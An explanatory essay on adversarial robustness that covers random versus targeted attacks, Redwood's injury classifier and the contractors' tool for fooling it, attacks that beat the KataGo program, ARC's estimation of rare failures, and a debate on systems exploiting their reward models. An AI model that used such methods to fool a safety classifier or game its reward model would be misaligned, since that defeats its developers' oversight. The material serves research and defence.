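An ordinary test set measures how often a model fails. Robust accuracy depends on how close the failures are to the test inputs, since it is the share of those inputs with no failure within a distance ε. The amount of search needed to find a failure matters most when an attacker may submit anything, as with prompts to a language model, because the attacker doesn't have to stay close to a given input.

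### Why random tests miss nearby failures

Suppose an input lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary in n dimensions. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a step of length ε. A random step that is k times as long mostly goes in other directions, and it crosses the boundary with a probability of about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}\right)$$

where Φ(−z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations below the mean. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55. A random change ten times as long as the successful attack therefore crosses the boundary about once in 70 million tries.

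Suppose the random changes have a fixed length and cross the boundary 0.13% of the time, which puts the boundary three standard deviations away. If a developer doubles that distance, a crossing takes six standard deviations and happens about once in a billion tries, so the failure rate under random changes falls more than a millionfold. An attacker can still find the right direction from a single gradient, so the search takes no more computation than before. The improvement stops only attackers whose largest allowed change is between the old distance and the new one.

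Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that the same thing can happen for nearly all of a dataset at once. In their simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are 2ε apart. The classifier labels an input by which side of the plane halfway between the centres it is on. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the balls overlap heavily, but almost all of each ball's volume is close to the plane that passes through its centre parallel to the classifier's boundary. Their bounds guarantee that the classifier mislabels at most about one input in 10 million, and that a change of length 0.2 can fool it on all but about one in 10 million. A random change of up to that length fools it at most about one time in 44,000.

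They also tested real networks. For the three smaller image collections in the table, they trained networks to tell two classes apart. For ImageNet, they used an already trained network with 1,000 classes. They attacked each image and, if the attack succeeded, applied 2,000 random changes to that image. The last three columns give the share of these images that the network misclassified after at least one random change, with changes up to two, five or ten times as long as the smallest successful attack.

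| Images | Open to attack | Up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

Random changes succeed more often on real networks than the flat-boundary calculation predicts. By that calculation, 2,000 random changes, each ten times the length of a successful attack, would succeed on only about 0.003% of CIFAR-10 images. The attacks may not have found the shortest possible changes, and real boundaries curve. Random changes of that size also damage the picture badly. But at twice the length of a successful attack, random testing finds almost nothing, so a tester who relied on it would conclude that these networks were very stable.

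Random changes are a good test only when the inputs are extremely close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, and random changes keep exposing failures at a constant rate, but with even a small margin, random changes miss them. Training on images with large random noise also did little to protect the CIFAR-10 networks from attacks, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

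Failures can also take a lot of computation to find when they are close. For example, Goldwasser and three other cryptographers described a hidden backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can exploit.

### An injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a system's failures both very rare and hard to find (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). In this system, a language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A second network, the classifier, scores how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury to a character. The system discards any sentence that scores above a threshold and generates another.

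People labelled 100,033 randomly drawn passages and judged 2,447 of them, or 2.4%, to be injurious. With a very strict threshold, the first version of the classifier missed only two of these, so about 0.003% of the passages that got through were injurious. The threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could generate another sentence. In tasks with few acceptable answers, such a strict threshold might reduce quality much more.

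The researchers then used adversarial training. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. Contractors also wrote examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After the classifier was trained on nearly 19,000 of these examples, contractors with the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to fool it, up from 13. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

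The strict threshold produced the entire, nearly thousandfold drop in the failure rate before any adversarial training. Adversarial training then doubled the effort needed to find a failure but did not measurably change the failure rate. The classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries both before and after that training.

The first classifier still shows that rare failures can be found cheaply. Redwood estimated that finding one of the classifier's failures by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 passages, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor using the tool could find one for about $8.

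The doubling may understate the improvement, because the passages that fooled the final classifier tended to be less blatant. The worst one in a small sample only implied that a character's father had died earlier, while in the worst one for the first classifier, a character had lost a hand. But the researchers found more blatant failures of the trained classifiers when they used the tool themselves, so part of the difficulty came from how the contractors searched. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions almost as often. Ziegler and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training had mostly removed old failures without creating new ones.

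### Go programs that keep losing to new attacks

The difficulty of finding failures is easier to measure in the board game Go, as the computing power needed to train an opponent that wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but earlier work produced an adversary that beat it in 97% of games, even though amateurs can beat that adversary. Players capture stones in Go by surrounding them. In the *cyclic attack*, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring.

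In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The attackers could run the defended program's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

KataGo's developer devised the first defence, which starts a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of games. They also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is more than it needs for superhuman play. The developer added examples of both kinds of attack to KataGo's training. A new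 adversary that used a larger ring still beat the resulting version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary and then retrained the program against it, repeating this for nine rounds. The final program usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. The ninth adversary, trained with about a quarter of the program's total computing power, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, after training with less than 5% of the program's computing power.

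However, that separate adversary won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, and further training didn't help. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at such settings. The defence therefore made failures much harder to find when the program examined many positions per move, though the ninth adversary shows that it didn't remove them.

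The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the vulnerability came from the original design. The new program reached the level of top human players, but it lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

Most of the successful attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. People see little difference between the variants and can easily counter all of them, but the programs had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round procedure, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, though this would require finding attacks with much less computing power.

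Average strength is a poor guide to worst-case strength in other games too. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that closely matched agents for a card game were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the paper trained only one opponent per agent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares two attackers who take moves away from a player, one choosing the moves deliberately and the other at random. In versions of a simple poker game, the deliberate attacker's advantage grew from 2.2 times with 50 game states to 4.8 times with 5,531. Random disturbances were a worse guide to deliberate ones in the larger games, as they are for classifiers with more dimensions.

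### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Redwood's two misses in about 100,000 passages are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per 100,000. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to estimate such rates without waiting for failures to happen. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses a simple stand-in for failure, in which a small language model reads a random prompt and picks one particular token, t, as the most likely next one. The task is to estimate how often this happens.

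*Importance sampling* draws prompts from a different source in which the event is much more common, then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x under the original source, q(x) is its probability under the new one, and M(x) is the token the model picks, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the model picks t and 0 otherwise.

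For example, suppose each prompt consists of eight random digits and the model picks t only when all eight are 7. The true probability is one in 100 million, so 65,536 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no such prompt. If the prompts instead come from a source that makes each digit a 7 half the time, about one in 256 consists entirely of 7s. Each of these gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)^8, or 0.00000256, to correct for the oversampling. The expected average is then 0.00000256/256, or exactly one in 100 million. The 65,536 samples would contain about 256 such prompts, enough to estimate the probability to within about 6%.

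The hard part is finding a good q. ARC tried two methods that use the model's gradients. One treats each position in the prompt separately and favours tokens that raise the model's score for t on average. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, using a procedure adapted from an automated jailbreak method. ARC tested both on models with one, two and four layers, estimating probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 with compute equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the model. Both gave better estimates than the alternatives. The random walk did better on the larger models, where the effect of one token depends more on the others.

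Importance sampling still relies on a guided search, so if the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero, however many exist. ARC gives an example in which the failure rate can be estimated without finding a failure. The model computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, and fails when it produces one particular output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces that output, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

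ARC therefore also tried estimating probabilities from the model's internal signals, which doesn't require an example of the failure. One method splits the signals from each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so a sample of 65,536 prompts gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, and it was less accurate than importance sampling in ARC's tests. ARC is still more interested in this approach because it might reveal failures that no search can find.

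A low estimated probability of failure would not by itself protect a model from attackers. If prompts consist of 40 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, each prompt has a probability of about 10^−188. A model could therefore fail on a prompt that an attacker can find, even though its failure rate is far too low for ARC's tests to detect. A developer could train the model to lower the estimated probability, but ARC notes that doing this with importance sampling is essentially adversarial training.

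### Whether systems need to be robust

If failures remain after every round of repair, developers can also try to limit the damage they cause. Gleave, who helped lead the Go research, recommends this approach in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Gleave defined robustness as "solved" if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, and estimated a 20% chance that it will be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it will be solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never will be.

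These are personal judgements, based partly on a decade of slow progress and the failures of superhuman Go programs. Gleave also sees hope in cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for most of history but have not broken the current standard, adopted in 2001, despite serious attempts.

Gleave worries most about models that help train or check other AI systems. Training a system with a reward model, for example, in effect attacks the reward model. Gleave compares making models more robust to fixing security holes in a program, and the alternative, *fault tolerance*, to limiting what a compromised program can do. Developers could use several independent checks, so that one might still give a warning if the others failed. They could also regularly return the main system to an earlier state and retrain it with an updated reward model, which would then only have to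 avoid being exploited in the same way twice.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real-world applications may not currently need robust models, because other design choices can remove the risk.

In the comments on *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a reader named Ryan objected that reward models don't need to be robust. If people keep rating the system's new answers, they will notice when it starts to exploit the reward model, and their ratings will correct the error, so the reward model only has to be accurate for the kinds of answers the system currently gives. Developers also usually penalise the system for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how hard it searches. On this view, weak robustness only increases the number of human ratings needed for training, and Ryan expected larger models to need fewer.

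Gleave agreed up to a point but replied that the number of extra ratings could be enormous. Suppose a reward model can go wrong in 30 independent ways. Thirty corrections are enough if each one permanently fixes one of them, but if every combination needs its own correction, it takes 2^30, or about a billion. Gleave argued that if so many ratings were needed, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people rate every answer. Adversarial training hasn't made models robust with a practical amount of resources, and Gleave saw no reason why ordinary human feedback should do better.

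The Go results give each of them some support. The programs quickly learned to beat each new adversary and kept beating the old ones, so corrections accumulated, as Ryan's argument requires. But the corrections generalised poorly, even among attacks that look alike to people. Such poor generalisation would make the number of corrections needed very large.

In a later exchange, Gleave mostly accepted that as long as people can judge the answers, the question is how many ratings training needs. The worst outcome would then be a system that keeps moving from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. Gleave and Ryan still disagreed about tasks too complex for people to judge. Gleave's concern seems stronger there, because Ryan's argument depends on people noticing the errors and correcting them.

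Stanislav Fort, who later studied perceptual manifolds with Salvatore, thinks researchers should solve robustness first, starting with images. Fort argued in 2024 that adversarial images are a small, well-defined version of the much larger problem of getting machines to share human judgements that nobody can write down. If so, researchers will have to solve the smaller problem before the larger one. Fort thinks a solution exists because people have one, and doubts that small changes could reliably fool people even if an attacker had full access to a brain. Fort considers adversarial training a dead end because it removes mistakes one at a time and there are far too many of them.

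Fort proposed the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, which takes some of its ideas from human vision. It seemed to match or beat the best earlier defences with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing power. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues designed an attack for it that removed most of its apparent robustness. This undermines Fort's evidence that rapid progress is possible, though it doesn't affect the argument from human vision, which didn't depend on that defence.

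Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They say progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and partly blame weak evaluations. They argue that the problems researchers now study in language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve. This supports Fort's proposal to start with images, but gives no reason to expect a quick solution.
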